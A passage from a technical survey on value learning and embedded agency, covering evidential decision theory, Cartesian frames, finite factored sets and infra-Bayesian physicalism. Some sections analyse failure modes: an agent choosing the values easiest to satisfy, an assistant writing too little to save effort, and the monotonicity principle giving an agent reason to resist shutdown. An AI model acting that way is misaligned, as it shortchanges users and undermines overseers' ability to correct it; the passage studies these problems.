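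The theorem rests on several assumptions, the most important being that the learner measures the simplicity of whole universes. A designer who favours simple people and simple environments separately gets a product prior by construction. The theorem shows that this designer counts shared parts twice, but not that the resulting learner is incoherent. The main version of the theorem also covers only universes in which every finite history is possible and the same kind of machine can produce each half separately. It takes the division into actions and percepts as given, so somebody must already have identified the person in the physical world. It also assumes a Solomonoff prior, which no real system can compute.

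The theorem also does not identify what the person and the world have in common. The link might involve the mistakes people make, but it might equally involve something irrelevant to what they want. A designer who accepts the theorem knows that the product prior leaves something out, but still has to find out what is missing.

### Choosing the action that would be good news

An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world follows evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the choice, and recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal view excludes, and because it suits current predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.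 Neither reason shows that the evidential view is correct in general.

The paper proves that agents of this kind, given a grain of truth, converge in repeated games to playing approximately the best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how much the others resemble them. It also remarks that such agents behave "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". This is harmless, and may be useful, when an agent is predicting another player's actions, but it is more worrying when the agent is learning what people value.

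In a 2017 post, *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski describes an agent whose utility function is whatever people would conclude after an idealised process of deliberation, perhaps with unlimited time and good information. The agent is an observation-utility maximizer, so it has no reason to tamper with a reward signal. But the deliberation is too long for it to compute, so it is uncertain about its own utility function. The people deliberating might well use AI systems to help them, including a copy of this agent.

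An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the deliberators will conclude either that comfort matters most or that understanding does. The agent can devote its resources to only one of them. Comfort is easy to provide, so providing it is worth 10 if the deliberators favour it. Understanding is hard to provide, so it is worth only 4 if they favour that. Providing the wrong one is worth nothing. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will favour understanding. But it also knows that its copy will be advising them and will probably reason as it does:

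| What the agent provides | Chance the deliberators favour it, ignoring the link | Expected value | Chance they favour it, given the agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Understanding | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what people value provides comfort, because choosing comfort would be a sign that people value it. An agent that ignores this link provides understanding instead.

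This agent is coherent. If it initially gives itself a 20 per cent chance of choosing comfort, its average opinion after choosing is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, the same as before. It has a single model, and it doesn't manipulate anybody. Christiano argued that a single-model agent has no reason to manufacture evidence about values, because it knows that its action cannot change them. The action doesn't change them here either, but the agent still prefers the action that would be good news.

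The agent may be right about the facts. If the copy has that much influence, the deliberators will favour comfort in six out of ten cases where the agent chooses it. But the reasoning is circular. The agent chooses comfort because the deliberators would probably approve, and they would approve because the copy advising them chose comfort for the same reason. People set up the deliberation to find out what matters, but its result partly reflects the agent's preference for easy work.

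Demski leans towards an agent that ignores the link and treats the result of the deliberation as fixed, whatever it chooses. In symbols, the evidential agent gives an action $a$ the value

$$V(a) = \sum_U P(U \mid a) \sum_W P(W \mid a, U)\,U(W),$$

where $U$ is a possible utility function and $W$ a possible state of the world. Ignoring the link means replacing $P(U \mid a)$ with $P(U)$. The agent then has nothing to gain from choosing as though the easiest values to satisfy were the right ones.

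An agent can make wishful choices without idealised deliberation. In the earlier example of a request for a 400-word summary, the assistant might believe that its users predict it perfectly. If it writes 50 words, it can then conclude that the user foresaw this and wanted 50, and the same reasoning applies to any other length. An evidential agent with even a slight reason to save effort will therefore write as little as it can. An agent that ignores the link between its choice and the user's prediction considers what people who make this request usually want, given what they have come to expect, and writes 500 words.

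But an agent that ignores all the evidence its choice provides will defect against its own copy. As a compromise based on the formula, the agent could use $P(U)$ for values and keep $P(W \mid a, U)$ for the rest of the world. It would then still write the right number of words, and it would cooperate with a copy because its choice is evidence about what the copy will do. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* don't need this distinction, because their rewards arrive as part of their percepts. Their actions can be evidence about how much reward they will get, but not about what deserves to be rewarded.

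A value learner needs a way to divide its joint model into parts, so that it can hold people's values fixed while letting everything else vary with its own choice. A hypothesis about a whole universe doesn't supply this division, because it gives probabilities for actions and percepts but has no separate variable for what people want.

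## Cartesian frames and factored sets: deriving independence instead of assuming it

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski, has developed two tools for dividing a model of a whole world. Both start from a set of possible worlds and are used to work out which divisions it allows. A Cartesian frame divides the worlds between an agent and its environment, and a finite factored set divides them into independent variables.

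### One set of worlds, several agents

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds $W$ as a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

Here $A$ contains the agent's options, $E$ contains the states the environment could be in, and $a \cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in environment $e$. A frame is one way of looking at $W$, so the same set of worlds can have many frames.

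Suppose a person can ask a dispensing machine for a medicine or stay silent, and the machine hears any request before it decides whether to give a dose. There are four possible worlds. With the machine as the agent, the frame looks like this:

| The machine's options | The person asks | The person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Always give a dose | Request, dose | No request, dose |
| Never give a dose | Request, no dose | No request, no dose |
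| Give a dose only if asked | Request, dose | No request, no dose |
| Give a dose only if not asked | Request, no dose | No request, dose |

Making the person the agent swaps the rows and columns:

| The person's options | Machine always gives | Machine never gives | Machine gives only if asked | Machine gives only if not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request, dose | Request, no dose | Request, dose | Request, no dose |
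| Stay silent | No request, dose | No request, no dose | No request, no dose | No request, dose |

If the person and the machine count as one team, the table shrinks to a single column with four rows, one for each world.

An agent *controls* a fact if one of its rows contains only worlds where the fact is true and another row contains only worlds where it is false. An agent *observes* a fact if it can make any of its choices depend on it. More exactly, for any two of its options, it must also have an option that gives the same result as one of them wherever the fact is true and the same result as the other wherever it is false. The three frames then differ as follows:

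| Who counts as the agent | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Whether the person gets a dose, and whether the dose matches the request | Whether the person asks |
| The person | Whether they ask | Nothing |
| Both together | Everything that distinguishes the four worlds | Nothing |

The request is an observation for the machine, an act for the person and part of an act for the team. The team observes nothing because there is nothing outside it to respond to.

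As long as the environment has at least one possible state, no agent both controls and observes the same fact. Even partial influence rules out observation. Suppose the machine could first show an advertisement that makes everybody ask. Whether an otherwise silent person asks would then depend on what the machine does, so the request would no longer count as an observation. This resembles the concern about riggable learning, where an agent's choices affect the evidence it learns from. But the definition does not distinguish slight influence from overwhelming influence.

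Garrabrant and colleagues also define operations that turn one frame into another. When an agent *commits*, it gives up some of its rows. If the machine commits to giving a dose only if asked, the person's table keeps only one column. The person can then get a dose by asking and avoid one by staying silent, so the machine's commitment has given them control of the dose.

*Externalising* moves part of the agent into the environment, and *internalising* does the reverse. These operations can express the earlier question of whether the hypothalamus belongs to the person who eats cake at midnight. Suppose the whole person can be hungry or not, and can eat or not. Externalising the hypothalamus turns hunger into a state of the environment. The remaining agent chooses among rules such as "eat only if hungry". It observes hunger, whereas the agent in the whole-person frame controls hunger.

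The framework doesn't determine where the boundary between agent and environment should go. It treats whatever is on the agent's side as free to choose, and you can put anything there, so you could draw a frame in which the atmosphere chooses whether to trap sunlight. The framework also has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a distribution over environments to future work, so a frame can represent what a machine could do about a person but not what it should believe about them.

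### Variables with a shared history

A frame must have a world for every combination of an agent's option and a state of the environment, which rules out some divisions. In the earlier example of a drug that may make people ask for more of it, only two of the four combinations were possible, so no frame could have the drug's effect on one side and the reliability of people's requests on the other. Finite factored sets can handle this case because they allow two variables to depend on the same underlying fact.

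*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) presents factored sets as an alternative to Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics. Pearl's methods require somebody to supply a list of variables, as do the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use. The list may be wrong before any inference begins, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. Garrabrant wants to start from only a set of worlds and their probabilities.

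A variable divides the worlds into groups, one for each of its values. A set of variables is a *factorization* if each variable has at least two values and every choice of one value per variable picks out exactly one world. In the medicine example, any two of the variables "request", "dose" and "the dose matches the request" form a factorization of the four worlds. The only other factorization is a single variable with a different value for each world.

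The *history* of a variable $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common:

$$X \perp Y \quad\text{when}\quad h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing.$$

The history of $X$ given $Z = z$ is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. The factors in the set must determine $X$ among the worlds where $Z = z$, and learning that $Z = z$ must not make them depend on any factors outside the set. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if their histories given $Z = z$ are disjoint for every value $z$.

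Garrabrant's main theorem links these definitions to probability. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if and only if

$$P(x, z)\,P(y, z) = P(x, y, z)\,P(z)$$

for all values $x$, $y$ and $z$, and for every distribution $P$ in which the factors are independent. The equation is the ordinary definition of conditional independence. The theorem therefore identifies the independence that holds whatever probabilities the factors have.

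### Three coin flips

Let $N$, $K$ and $L$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. A person makes a mistake when $N$ and $K$ are both 1, and the agent's action has some effect when $N$ and $L$ are both 1. You could think of $N$ as a fact about brains, $K$ as a fact about the person's situation and $L$ as a fact about the action.

The history of the mistake is $\{N, K\}$, and the history of the effect is $\{N, L\}$. Both contain $N$, so the two events are not orthogonal.

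| What the agent knows | Chance of the mistake | Chance of the effect | Chance of both | Chance of both if they were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about $N$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| $N = 1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| $N = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While $N$ is unknown, seeing the mistake raises the probability of the effect from 1/4 to 1/2, because the mistake can happen only if $N$ is 1. A product prior with the same marginal probabilities would leave it at 1/4. Once the agent knows $N$ is 1, the mistake depends only on $K$ and the effect only on $L$, so the events are independent. If $N$ is 0, neither can happen and both histories are empty.

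This is the simplest version of the argument from shared facts. The human model and the world model can be separate only after the agent has conditioned on the facts they share.

The product prior makes its largest proportional errors about shared mechanisms that the agent considers unlikely. If $N$ is 1 with probability $p$, both events occur with probability $p/4$, but the product of their separate probabilities is $p^2/4$. With $p = 0.01$, the product prior underestimates the chance of both events by a factor of 100.

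Rough knowledge of the shared fact reduces the dependence without removing it. Suppose the agent has a test for $N$ that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the result is positive. The mistake and the effect now each have probability 0.45, and both occur with probability 0.225. If they were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.203.

Conditioning on the wrong fact can even create dependence. $N$ and $K$ start out independent, but if the agent learns that the person made no mistake, it knows they can't both be 1. Evidence that either is 1 is then evidence that the other is 0. So an agent can't separate its models just by gathering as many facts as possible. It has to find the shared facts, and in a real brain there may be thousands, including some that nobody has thought of.

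### More than one factorization

Choosing the factors is also difficult. The three coins have eight equally likely outcomes, and Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations of a set of eight. All of them fit the coins' probabilities perfectly, because the factors of any factorization are independent when every outcome is equally likely.

The choice of factorization affects what counts as separate. We can replace $L$ with $L'$, which is 1 if $K$ and $L$ match and 0 otherwise. $N$, $K$ and $L'$ are also independent fair coin flips, and they pick out the same eight worlds. But working out $L$ now requires both $K$ and $L'$, so $K$ is in the history of the effect as well as the mistake, even when $N$ is known. The two events are still independent given $N$, but under this factorization that is a numerical coincidence that would disappear if $L'$ were biased.

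Unequal probabilities can help narrow the choice. Suppose 80 per cent of a shop's customers type in their home address and the rest type in their office address. One time in ten, whatever the customer typed, the label printer prints the other address instead. About 74 per cent of the labels then show a home address. Misprints are independent of what customers typed but not of what the labels show, since 3 per cent of the home labels are wrong, compared with 31 per cent of the office labels.

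Garrabrant defines one variable as coming before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. He proves that when the typed address is independent of whether it is misprinted, and misprints sometimes happen, the typed address comes before the printed one in every factored set that fits. A learner could therefore tell the original from the copy by statistics alone. But if half the customers typed each address, misprints would be independent of both the typed and the printed address, and the statistics would not show which came first.

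The same reasoning might identify natural concepts. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. One could invent the word "bleen" for symbols that are either blue and 0 or green and 1. Colour and number are factors, and bleen is derived from them. This distinction could help with the pointers problem by showing which variables an agent's model and a person's model are likely to have in common. But people also care about derived variables, such as health, which depends on many facts about a body.

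Garrabrant also allows for latent factors, which a value learner would need because shared facts about brains are often hidden. But latent factors make inference harder. His paper gives no upper limit on how large a factored set one would have to consider, and it leaves open whether any procedure could always decide if one variable must come before another.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant's proofs cover only finite sets of worlds. Later work on *factored space models* removes this restriction. *A theory of structural independence* gives a general definition of a history and proves that histories determine exactly which independences follow from assuming that the basic variables are independent. *Structural* independence comes from how variables depend on the factors rather than from their precise probabilities. In the coin example, the mistake and the effect are structurally independent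 given $N$ if the factors are $N$, $K$ and $L$, but not if $L'$ replaces $L$.

Factored space models are meant as an alternative to causal graphs, which have trouble when some variables completely determine others. Normally, a graph's arrows must imply all the independences in the data and no others. When relationships are deterministic, generally no graph can meet this requirement.

Such relationships are hard to avoid when an agent models a person at several levels of detail. A complete description of someone's brain would determine whether they are thirsty, so the agent can't treat "thirsty" and the brain state as separate variables joined by a bit of noise. In a factored space, both are variables with histories, and the history of the finer one contains that of the coarser one.

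### Learning the factors from data

If nobody can write down the right factors, a learning system might find them. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) gives an algorithm that works out a network of dependencies among observed variables from their joint probabilities. It treats a set of variables as prime if no part can be split off. The agent can then model each piece separately, which is easier than modelling the whole system. But the algorithm still starts from a list of variables, so somebody must already have decided what to measure.

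In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied whether neural networks find factors without being given any. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Five hidden processes ran in parallel, and each of the 432 symbols stood for one combination of their outputs. Nothing in the data indicated that each symbol had five parts.

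Each process needed three numbers to describe its state. Because these are normalised, they vary in only two dimensions. A network could track every combination of states together or track each process separately:

$$3^5 - 1 = 242 \text{ dimensions} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 5 \times (3 - 1) = 10 \text{ dimensions}.$$

When the processes were independent, about 10 dimensions came to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's internal activity. Tracking all the combinations would have taken 135 dimensions by the same measure. The network used the smaller representation even when it had room for the larger one.

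A network can track the processes separately without losing information if they are independent given the symbols it has seen, even if they influence one another's outputs. Shai and colleagues tested this case and again found factored representations. They then linked the processes so that they remained dependent even given those symbols. The networks still learned a factored representation early in training, although it made their predictions worse, and only gradually added dimensions to represent the links.

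This could help value learning, because a network may discover parts of the world that nobody has labelled, but it may also separate things that belong together. If a system like this learned about people and their surroundings, it might start with something close to a product prior even though no designer chose one. The training data would need enough evidence of the shared facts to correct that prior, and evidence about rare mechanisms is scarce. However, Shai and colleagues used artificial data whose structure they knew, so their experiments do not show how large language models divide people from the rest of the world.

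### Applications to value learning

None of these papers applies either tool to learning what people want. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames to model worlds with several optimisers, but it is about making simulated optimisers safe. The most prominent posts in LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index are introductions, toy examples and reformulations.

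Garrabrant suggests uses in embedded agency that he calls speculative, and some of them fit problems that value learners have, such as mutual prediction. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, introduces the subject with a chess player whose guess about the opponent's next move affects their own move, which then affects the opponent's. This looks like a causal loop. Garrabrant suggests that the guess is a coarser variable than the move it predicts, so the guess can come before the player's decision and the opponent's move after it.

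He also defines observation for an embedded agent. Let $A$ be the agent's choice of policy, $E$ an event and $W$ everything the agent cares about. The agent observes $E$ if $A$ is orthogonal to whether $E$ happens, and also orthogonal to $W$ when $E$ does not happen. It can then safely assume that $E$ is true, because its choice makes no difference to $E$ and would not matter if $E$ were false.

The request for a 400-word summary does not meet this definition. The user chose the number by predicting the agent's policy, so the policy and the request have a shared history.

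Factored sets also give an exact way to construct some counterfactuals. You take the actual world and replace the values of certain factors with their values in another world. This works for a variable only if its value determines every factor in its history. "The agent is switched off" doesn't qualify, because it leaves open whether the designers never pressed the switch or the power failed. Garrabrant's weaker condition allows such a variable if the missing detail doesn't affect anything the agent cares about, but here that detail changes what the designers would write in their note.

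Finally, he suggests that an agent might assume orthogonality to make a decision, even when it is only approximately true. Demski's proposal for the agent whose copy advises the deliberators can be read this way. The agent treats people's values as orthogonal to its own policy, although the copy's reasoning is part of the history of what the deliberators conclude. A designer who wrote the assumption down as orthogonality would at least know to check which factors affect both the agent's policy and the process that is supposed to reveal people's values.

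A designer would still have to say which variable represents those values. Suppose someone prefers either coffee or tea, and either always picks the drink they prefer or always picks the other one. Their preference and their reliability factorize the four possible worlds, but so do preference and drink, and reliability and drink. The learner sees only the drink, so it has no patterns of independence between observed variables that could favour one of these factorizations over the others.

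## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: one set of hypotheses for physics and minds

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel treat both the agent and the person as programs that the physical world may or may not be running. One hypothesis covers the physics, the programs and the connection between them, so the agent never has to combine separate spaces of human models and world models. Cartesian frames and factored sets, by contrast, divide up a set of worlds that somebody has already chosen, and neither shows where in those worlds a person's wants are.

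The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed for agents that cannot count on realizability.

### Planning for the worst case within a hypothesis

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an agent that sees one bit a day. The agent has a hypothesis that fits the bits on even days, but none that fits the odd days. A Bayesian agent may then learn to predict neither, because each hypothesis must also give probabilities for the odd days. A hypothesis that is wrong about the even days can end up more probable than one that is right about them if it happens to fit the odd days better.

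An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd days open. It is a set of probability distributions, which here would contain every distribution in which the even bits follow the pattern. The set must be convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges a plan with reward $f$ by the worst expected reward that any distribution in the set $\Psi$ allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

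It then chooses the plan with the best worst case. This kind of uncertainty, represented by a set of distributions rather than one, is called Knightian uncertainty.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but they don't describe the people around it, who may react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose it has to carry soup across a kitchen. The short route passes people who are cooking, and the robot knows only that it would avoid a spill between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. On the long route it avoids a spill 75 per cent of the time. A Bayesian robot that spread its belief evenly over the range would rate the short route at 80 per cent and take it. An infra-Bayesian robot rates the short route by its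 worst case, 60 per cent, and so takes the long route.

This need not make the robot permanently overcautious. A vague hypothesis and a precise one can both be true. An agent that learns well against all its hypotheses does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the cooks always step aside at noon and one of the robot's hypotheses includes this, the robot can learn to use the short route then.

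So far, the cooks are only a source of unpredictable movement. The robot knows its reward function from the start and has no beliefs about what they want.

### Physics and programs in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel think Cartesian agents have the wrong kind of hypothesis. Such an agent predicts its own observations, so the laws of physics are not enough. It also needs *bridge rules*, which translate, for example, quantum fields into the pixels of its camera. These rules are probably longer than the laws.

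They also allow absurd hypotheses to be short. When somebody throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's observations, so an agent that favours short hypotheses has to take seriously the idea that a constant of physics changes at that moment. In terms of physics, a covered camera is an extremely complicated event that no simple law would single out.

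A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules. It concerns two sets:

- $\Gamma$ contains the "computational universes". Each one, $\gamma$, assigns an output to every program under consideration. In one of them the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, and in another it outputs 42.
- $\Phi$ contains the possible histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis can describe these in its own vocabulary, such as tennis balls or atoms.

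A hypothesis $\Xi$ is a convex set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma, \varphi)$, with one element from each set. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. The important part is how $\gamma$ and $\varphi$ depend on each other. For example, if someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number on the display depends on what 7 × 9 is.

### A universe with one lamp

The *bridge transform* uses this dependence to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

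In a simple example, the universe consists of a lamp, which is either green or red. The only program checks whether 91 is prime, and outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent has no idea what the output will be.

| The lamp | Chance of green if the output is 1 | Chance of green if the output is 0 | Probability that the universe runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
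| Has nothing to do with the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Shows the output unreliably | 0.8 | 0.1 | At least 0.7 |

The unreliable lamp's two possible output distributions overlap by 0.1 on green and 0.2 on red. This total of 0.3 could occur without the universe having settled the answer. The remaining 0.7, the total variation distance between the distributions, requires the universe to have settled it.

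In general, the transform adds a third element, $\alpha$, the set of computational universes that the physical history leaves open. In the lamp universe, $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ means that nothing physical depends on the answer, so the program is not running. If $\alpha$ contains only one output, the program is running. A distribution $\omega$ over triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)$ belongs to the transformed hypothesis if $\gamma$ is always in $\alpha$ and $\omega$ passes the following test.

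1. Choose any rule $s$ that replaces each computational universe with a computational universe.
2. Apply $s$ to $\gamma$, leaving $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ as they are.
3. Discard the cases where the new $\gamma$ is not in $\alpha$.
4. Ignore $\alpha$, and check that $\Xi$ allows what remains.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\;\chi_{\gamma \in \alpha}\;(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\omega \;\in\; \Xi \quad \text{for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma,$$

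where $\chi$ discards the inconsistent cases and $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$. If physics really leaves an answer open, then changing that answer should never contradict the hypothesis.

### Why a single distribution is not enough

The test shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives a probability of 0.5 to 91 being prime, and the lamp has nothing to do with the answer. The program should then count as not running, so let $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ throughout. The rule that changes every output to 0 makes the output 0 with probability 1. The test fails because the agent's hypothesis contains a single distribution, in which that probability is 0.5.

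Passing the test without losing any probability requires $\alpha$ to contain just the actual output. The program then counts as running in a universe where nothing depends on it. The same is true of every other program, so the transform no longer distinguishes what the universe computes from what it doesn't. An infra-Bayesian agent that is completely uncertain about the answer allows every probability from 0 to 1, so it passes.

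Something similar happens when the agent considers its own choices. To evaluate an action, a physicalist agent keeps only the distributions in which its own program is certain to output that action. A Bayesian agent that gives itself a 30 per cent chance of raising its left hand has only one distribution, and it can't keep that one because raising the hand isn't certain in it. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about its own output has a distribution for each option in which that option is certain, so it avoids the division by zero that other embedded agents run into.

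### How an agent finds itself

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action. In the interview, Kosoy imagines such an agent asking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two outputs its program might give for the input "red room", raising the left hand or raising the right. If the physical world would differ depending on which output the program gives, then the universe is running the program on that input, which is what seeing a red room means for a physicalist agent.

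The hypothesis doesn't need to label the agent's body or camera. The number of copies of the program doesn't matter either, only whether the universe runs it on a given input. Kosoy defends this by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy of its software or two.

The agent's losses depend on $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, that is, on which programs run and what they output, so it can care about people it never observes. Two agents with different sensors can also have the same loss function, which is useful if one is a person and the other is supposed to help that person.

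### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses this framework in a proposal for value learning, Physicalist Superimitation. An earlier version had the name PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The simplest form of the proposal treats each hypothesis as follows:

1. Find all the agents among the programs that the universe runs.
2. Pick out the one that is the user.
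3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, counting within each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's user. With $\Theta$ for a hypothesis and $U_\Theta$ for the utility function of its user, this is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\Theta P(\Theta)\;\mathbb{E}_\Theta[U_\Theta \mid \pi].$$

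This theory is near the opposite extreme from a product prior, because the hypothesis about the world determines the human model. Once the AI has settled on $\Theta$, it has nothing further to learn about what the user wants.

In the earlier example of the drug that may make people ask for more of it, a hypothesis includes the drug's effect on the brain once. Both what a drugged user's requests mean and what happens if the AI hands out the drug follow from that effect. The AI's decision to hand out the drug is the output of another program in the same universe. But the physics does not settle whether a drugged person is the user's program with an unusual input or a different program. The proposal would have to decide this by how it describes programs.

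### Inferring the utility function

The inference uses a measure of how well a utility function explains a policy. Let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of a utility function $U$. Let $b(U)$ be the number of bits it takes to specify a policy that does at least as well as the user's by the standards of $U$. The score of $U$ is

$$b(U) - K(U).$$

A good explanation is one by which the user does impressively well and which is short to state. Suppose the user's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. With invented numbers, the candidates might score like this:

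| Utility function | $b(U)$ | $K(U)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal the user pursues well but imperfectly | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| A reward for doing exactly what the user does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The opposite of the user's goal | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Zero for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations all lose under this score, and Kosoy disputes their claim that behaviour cannot reveal a utility function. This does not refute their theorem, because the score assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which is the sort of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann thought a learner would need. The assumption is attractive because it is short and does not refer to particulars of human life, such as anger or insults.

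It may still give the wrong answer about someone who is very effective at doing what they wish they didn't do. A smoker who always manages to find cigarettes scores well on a utility function that values cigarettes. Kosoy responds to worries about irrationality by arguing that people who learn about their errors tend to change their behaviour, which suggests that the errors come from noise or from limited time and information. That would help with many biases, since the AI has the user's whole program and could consider what that program would do if better informed, but not with the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, who would refuse a treatment that works for everybody.

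The inference also presumably becomes exact only for a perfectly rational user, who would need no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of having the AI pursue it more competently. Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage that does not depend on more precise inference, such as a computer that can run calculations the user can't.

A more elaborate version of the proposal also infers the user's prior, so that the woman who walks round the frozen pond can count as a competent agent who thinks the ice is thin. But some changes to the utility function and the prior cancel out and leave the same decision problem. Kosoy notes that one should therefore expect to recover only the product of the two. In the same way, the person who crosses town could be after either a likely small prize or an unlikely large one.

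### Keeping other programs from being taken for the user

The AI's designers want it to serve its user, but it may also detect other people, animals, companies and AI systems. PreDCA required the user to be a precursor of the AI, meaning an agent that could have prevented the AI from running. This excludes every agent the AI later creates, but it includes many people who had no part in the project.

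Physicalist Superimitation uses cause and effect to narrow the choice. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it outputs, while it watches the user through a camera. Each quickly affects what the other observes, and no other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI so early in the AI's history. Designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room qualifies. Kosoy compares a mistake here to *The Fly*, in which a scientist enters a teleporter with an insect.

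The earlier puzzle about the hypothalamus applies here too, because the user's hypothalamus is also in the room and might count as a second user. A threshold for how agent-like a program must be could exclude it. If the threshold did not exclude it, the rule against multiple users would discard even the true hypothesis.

The same loop identifies when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI infers values only from the user's program as it was before then, so it gains nothing by changing the user afterwards. This has a similar effect to the counterfactual repair for riggable learning, but the AI does not have to imagine ten years in which nobody switched it on. This approach may have a similar drawback if the user's values later change for good reasons.

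Christiano pointed out that intelligent beings in another possible universe might simulate an AI to mislead it. A Cartesian AI needs long bridge rules to place itself in the ordinary world, but the simulators can design their simulation to need only short ones. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, the AI considers it $2^{100}$ times as likely, and the simulators can then control what the AI expects to happen. A physicalist AI doesn't use bridge rules, so such hypotheses lose most of their advantage.

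Kosoy also conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. If so, the AI would not accept a simulation that its user would reject. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and it applies to the user only if people reason enough like physicalist agents.

### The monotonicity problem

In the lamp universe, the bridge transform gave only a lower limit on the probability that the program runs. This was deliberate, because the agent can never rule out that a more detailed description of the lamp would show its atoms checking whether 91 is prime.

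But the agent plans for the worst case. Suppose the program is a detailed simulation of somebody in agony, and the agent would prefer it not to run. In the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does, so this preference can't affect its choices. Only preferences in favour of running programs have any effect. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's loss must never go up because more programs run.

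One odd consequence is that a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Another is that if the agent has several copies, only the best-off one counts. Most people think that some lives and some worlds would be worse than nothing, and an AI that tried to learn this preference from its user could not represent it.

Kosoy and Appel are not sure what to think about this. They find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but people are not perfect physicalists. They also consider the possibilities that the formalism is wrong, that an agent can never be certain death is final, or that we should accept the consequences.

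They also argue that the practical harm might be small. The AI would choose something worse over the destruction of everything, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to.

This is less reassuring for an AI that has to predict people. A detailed simulation of someone suffering may be the easiest way to find out how they would react, and a monotonic AI would not count the suffering as a reason against running it.

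### The non-monotonic version

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a revision whose mathematics Kosoy devised. The original "liberal" transform includes every distribution that passes the test, while the new "conservative" one starts from those in which physics leaves as much open as possible. It therefore counts a program as running only to the extent that the hypothesis requires. The unreliable lamp now gives a probability of only 0.7, and the universe with the unconnected lamp does not run the program. An agent can therefore prefer that a program not run. Ogren argues that it would also avoid simulating suffering in detail and use rougher prediction methods instead.

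The revision gives up a desirable property of the original, that learning more only rules possibilities out. In a universe with a single physical state and one program whose output is unknown, the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the program is not running, since nothing depends on it. A hypothesis can't contain a definite answer unless something computes it, so once the agent learns the output, it becomes certain that the program is running, a possibility it had previously ruled out.

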